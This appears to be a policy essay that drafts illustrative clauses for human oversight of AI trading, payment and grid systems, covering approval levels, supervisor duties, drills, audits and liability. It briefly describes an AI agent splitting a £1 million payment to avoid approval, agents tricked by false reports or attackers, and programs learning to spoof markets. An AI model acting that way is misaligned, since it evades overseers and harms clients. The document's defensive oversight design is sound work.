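Regulators are already supposed to identify which of IOSCO's four levels of human involvement applies to a firm's AI system, according to *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms* (2026), a guide by the software vendor ipushpull. A statute also has to set the minimum level, which depends mainly on how fast harm occurs and whether anyone can undo it.

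| | Somebody can undo the harm | Nobody can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A person has time to respond | A person monitors the software and can stop it. Example: loan offers at the wrong interest rate, which the bank can correct | A person approves the action first. Example: a large payment to a new account |
| Harm comes too fast for a person | An automatic control stops the software, and a person reviews what happened. Example: a fraud filter that blocks thousands of valid cards | An automatic control stops the software at a limit that people set beforehand, and a person approves the restart. Example: a program that keeps buying shares |

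Firms will tend to overestimate how fast their staff can respond, so the law should use times measured in drills. The average drill time is too generous. If nine drills take 20 seconds each and the tenth takes three minutes, the average is 36 seconds, but staff may well respond to a real fault as slowly as they did in the tenth drill.

> *Illustrative clause 2.* (1) A person must approve an action beforehand if it could cause serious harm that nobody can undo, unless waiting would itself cause serious harm. (2) If software could cause serious harm before a supervisor can respond, the firm must have an automatic control that stops it in time. (3) A supervisor must always be able to bring the software to a safe state. (4) A firm must treat linked actions as one action.

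Without the last part, an AI agent could avoid approval for a £1 million payment by making a thousand payments of £1,000.

### Who supervises, and with what powers

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. An exam can test knowledge, and a drill can show whether someone stays calm. Intentions depend partly on pay, because a supervisor whose bonus rises with a program's profits has a reason to delay stopping it.

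Appointing more people can make supervision worse if each relies on the others. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a template for documenting who oversees an AI system and how. When they applied it to hiring software with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would feel responsible. One person therefore has to be in charge at any given moment, even if several people watch.

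> *Illustrative clause 3.* For each system, the firm must name a senior manager who is accountable for it and one supervisor who is in charge at any given time. Supervisors must record each handover. A supervisor must have passed an exam on the relevant law and on that system within the past year. The firm must set the exam, and the regulator must approve it.

Staffing has to allow for several faults at once. One supervisor may cope easily with ten trading programs on a normal day. If a market shock disrupts all ten and the supervisor needs 40 seconds to deal with each, the last keeps trading for almost seven minutes. To shorten that delay, the firm needs more supervisors or a single control that stops all the programs.

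People who approve individual decisions need a different kind of protection. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. A loan officer could record a preliminary decision in the same way, which would also make it possible to count how often the officer changed it after seeing the suggestion.

> *Illustrative clause 4.* The supervisor in charge may stop the software without permission. A firm may not punish a supervisor for stopping the software in good faith, or link a supervisor's pay to the firm's profits or to the number of decisions approved. The firm must have enough supervisors on duty to deal with simultaneous faults. Where practicable, a person who approves decisions must record a preliminary view before seeing the software's recommendation.

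### Proving that oversight works

A regulator can easily check that a firm has appointed and trained an overseer. Bauer calls such procedures a poor proxy for what the AI Act demands, a person who can actually override the system. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also warn that compliance is hard to test, because standard methods may not capture how people, software and organisations affect one another.

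Drills can measure part of this. Suppose a firm simulates 100 faults on a copy of its trading system, and the average loss is £400,000 with the automatic limits alone. Supervisors are a safeguard if they reduce that loss to £150,000, but the firm should not rely on them if they reduce it only to £390,000.

A test with few planted faults gives only a rough estimate of a supervisor's success rate. If a supervisor catches 18 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If a team catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. A regulator should therefore judge a firm mainly by its team's combined results, and use individual results to decide who needs more practice.

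The law also has to specify what happens when the evidence is missing or poor. Green proposes that governments not use the algorithm in that case. A trading firm could keep using its program within tighter limits, since a low enough limit prevents serious harm even if nobody is watching. That won't work for a large payment that nobody can recall, so the firm making it would have to leave the decision to people until its reviewers passed.

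> *Illustrative clause 5.* Before using the software, and every six months afterwards, the firm must test its supervisors with simulated faults, some unannounced. It must report to the regulator missed faults, needless stops and response times. Until the results show that supervision reduces harm, the firm must set its automatic limits as if nobody were supervising the software, and may not use the software for actions that need approval under clause 2.

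Green's public approval stage suits a state agency better than a trading firm. Publishing a firm's detailed drill results would show rivals and attackers which faults it tends to miss. The regulator could publish combined figures for the industry and keep each firm's results confidential.

### Audit, and harm between firms

An auditor who only reads the firm's drill reports can't tell whether the drills were too easy, so the auditor should rerun some of them with new faults. The auditor should also have access to the code when needed, but Fletcher and Le go too far in calling data checks without code access an empty exercise, because an auditor can learn a lot by feeding a model altered data and watching how its decisions change.

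> *Illustrative clause 6.* The regulator must appoint the auditor and charge the firm for the audit. The auditor must repeat a sample of drills with new faults, and may inspect code, data and records wherever the firm or its supplier keeps them. The auditor must send the report directly to the regulator.

No audit of one firm will reveal that ten firms' programs are about to sell together. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose four layers of control for AI in finance:

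- Small control modules beside each model respond within milliseconds.
- The firm runs its own controls across all its models.
- Regulators run AI agents that look for collusion and instability in anonymised data from many firms.
- Independent auditors check the system separately.

They argue that periodic reviews are inadequate for systems that keep learning, and apply their design to a case in which several trading programs learn to spoof. The third layer fills a gap, but it also gives the regulator its own AI system to supervise. An attacker may try to take over that system, so the proposal spreads control across independent modules. A statute could give the regulator the right to collect live data now and leave the choice of tools open until trials show which work.

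### Sanctions

In 2011 the SEC charged the AXA Rosenberg investment group with concealing an error that had disabled a risk control in its model. As Fletcher and Le recount, investors lost $217 million before the group secretly corrected the error. A law that punishes errors as severely as their concealment would encourage more people to hide their errors.

Liability should also differ between firms and individuals. A firm profits from the software and can insure against its faults, so it is reasonable to make the firm pay without proof of intent. This also deals with Azzutti's problem of a program that manipulates the market without instructions to do so. For a manager, the better test is whether they took reasonable steps.

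Proof is another difficulty, because the firm holds the evidence. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as Bauer explains. An oversight law could let courts make a similar presumption when records are missing.

> *Illustrative clause 7.* A firm that breaches this Act must compensate those harmed, whether or not it intended the harm. The named manager is liable only if they failed to take reasonable steps. If the firm can't produce the records this Act requires, a court must presume a breach unless the firm proves otherwise. Concealing a fault carries a higher penalty than causing one, and prompt reporting reduces the penalty.

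### A runaway order router

Suppose a broker's router normally trades £200 million of shares a day for clients. A fault makes it buy an extra £2 million of shares a second that no client ordered. If supervisors take 40 seconds to stop it, the broker owns £80 million of unwanted shares and loses £4 million if their price then falls 5%.

Clause 1 covers the router even though it contains no AI, and clause 2 requires an automatic stop. But the broker might set the stop to trigger at £250 million of total daily trading, so that the stop never interrupts clients. If the fault began at the start of the day, it would take about two minutes to reach that limit. A separate limit of £1 million on shares without a matching client order would stop the router in half a second, with a loss of £50,000.

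The draft leads to the better limit only if it sets a figure for "serious harm". Otherwise the broker can decide for itself that £4 million isn't serious.

> *Illustrative addition to clause 2.* The regulator must set the level of harm that counts as serious for each type of service.

The draft wouldn't stop a technician from installing software wrongly, but it would have exposed a limit like Knight's, which wasn't connected to anything. A simulated fault would have exceeded that limit without being stopped.

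### An automatic grid device

Clause 2 would let a recloser cut power to a faulty line at once, but would require a person to approve each attempt to restore power, because restoring it can start a fire.

That is sensible on a hot, windy day in a dry forest. In a winter storm, 600 reclosers might operate within an hour. If checking each one took two minutes, the utility would need 20 operators for that hour. Meanwhile, thousands of homes would lose their heating over faults that would have cleared by themselves. The draft would make the grid worse unless a person could approve the device's settings in advance. An engineer could, for example, disable automatic restoration in high-risk areas on days with a fire warning and allow it everywhere else.

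> *Illustrative addition to clause 2.* The regulator may accept a person's advance approval of a device's settings, for stated conditions, instead of approval for each action.

A trading firm might ask for the same treatment and have its head of trading "approve the settings" of an AI agent for all market conditions. The regulator should refuse unless the firm can predict and test how the system will behave under those settings. That is much easier to do for a recloser than for an agent that acts on whatever it reads.

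### An AI agent managing client money

An investment firm uses one AI agent to manage £20,000 for each of 5,000 clients. The agent reads a false report that a bond fund is in trouble and decides to sell £4,000 of it from every account. Each sale is small, but together they are worth £20 million, and clause 2 treats them as one action. If the combined sale could cause serious harm, the agent needs a supervisor's approval before it sells. Ten minutes may be enough for the supervisor to find out that the report is false.

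Fraud is harder to stop. Suppose an attacker tricks the agent into sending £900 from each of 300 accounts. If all the money goes to one new account, the firm can see the link and hold the payments. If it goes to 300 different accounts, each payment looks ordinary to the supervisor, but the client would know at once that they had never heard of the recipient. The firm should therefore have a supervisor look for patterns across accounts and also ask clients to confirm new recipients. Kurshan and colleagues similarly recommend giving AI less autonomy when it deals with clients than when it works inside the firm.

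The draft fails when the client runs the agent, because neither the client nor the broker can supervise it properly. The Dutch regulator's idea of a responsible sponsor for each trading agent would help.

> *Illustrative clause 8.* A bank or broker may accept instructions from a customer's AI agent only if an identified person or firm has accepted responsibility for the agent and can stop it.

Many customers would probably name themselves as the overseer without reading the terms. A low daily limit on the agent's spending would protect most of them better than their signature would.

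### Objections to the law as a whole

The law would cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. If supervisors, drills and audits cost £600,000 a year, a firm with revenue of £6 million would spend 10% of it, and a firm with £6 billion would spend 0.01%. Azzutti's concern about competition matters for safety too, because fewer firms may mean less variety among models. The law could reduce small firms' disadvantage, though not remove it, by letting a small firm keep a supervisor on call instead of on duty, provided an auditor has confirmed that its automatic limits prevent serious harm.

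Some trading would move to places with weaker rules. The law can cover some of this trading by applying to every broker and exchange that gives access to the domestic market, so that a foreign firm's program has to meet the same conditions. It can't cover foreign exchanges that trade the same shares or related contracts, and a crash there can spread within seconds. Agreement between countries would help more. IOSCO designed its toolkit to work under different regulatory systems, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), but the toolkit isn't binding. The risk of losing business is a good reason to coordinate the rules and avoid pointless paperwork, but a weak reason to drop automatic limits, since the domestic market would bear much of the damage from a runaway program.

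The regulator may have no authority over software suppliers. Azzutti suggests extending some duties to them, as the AI Act does. Where that isn't possible, the regulator can prohibit firms from using software unless the contract gives their auditor access. One small broker has little bargaining power with a large AI company, but the company has more reason to agree if every regulated customer needs the same terms. The threat of a ban is weaker once many firms depend on one product, because banning it overnight could stop trading or payments at all of them. The law should therefore require each firm to have a tested way to operate without it.

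In the United States, a state law could also conflict with federal rules. Federal securities law prevents states from adding requirements for brokers on matters such as record keeping and financial responsibility, so several of these clauses would probably be invalid if a state applied them to share trading. Trading rules therefore need to come from Congress or the federal regulators. The federal government also regulates electricity transmission between states, while states mostly regulate local distribution. A state has more freedom with its own agencies and local utilities, and could start there with drills and published results. That would be a cheap way to test whether the supervisors reduce harm before anyone extends the law to private firms.
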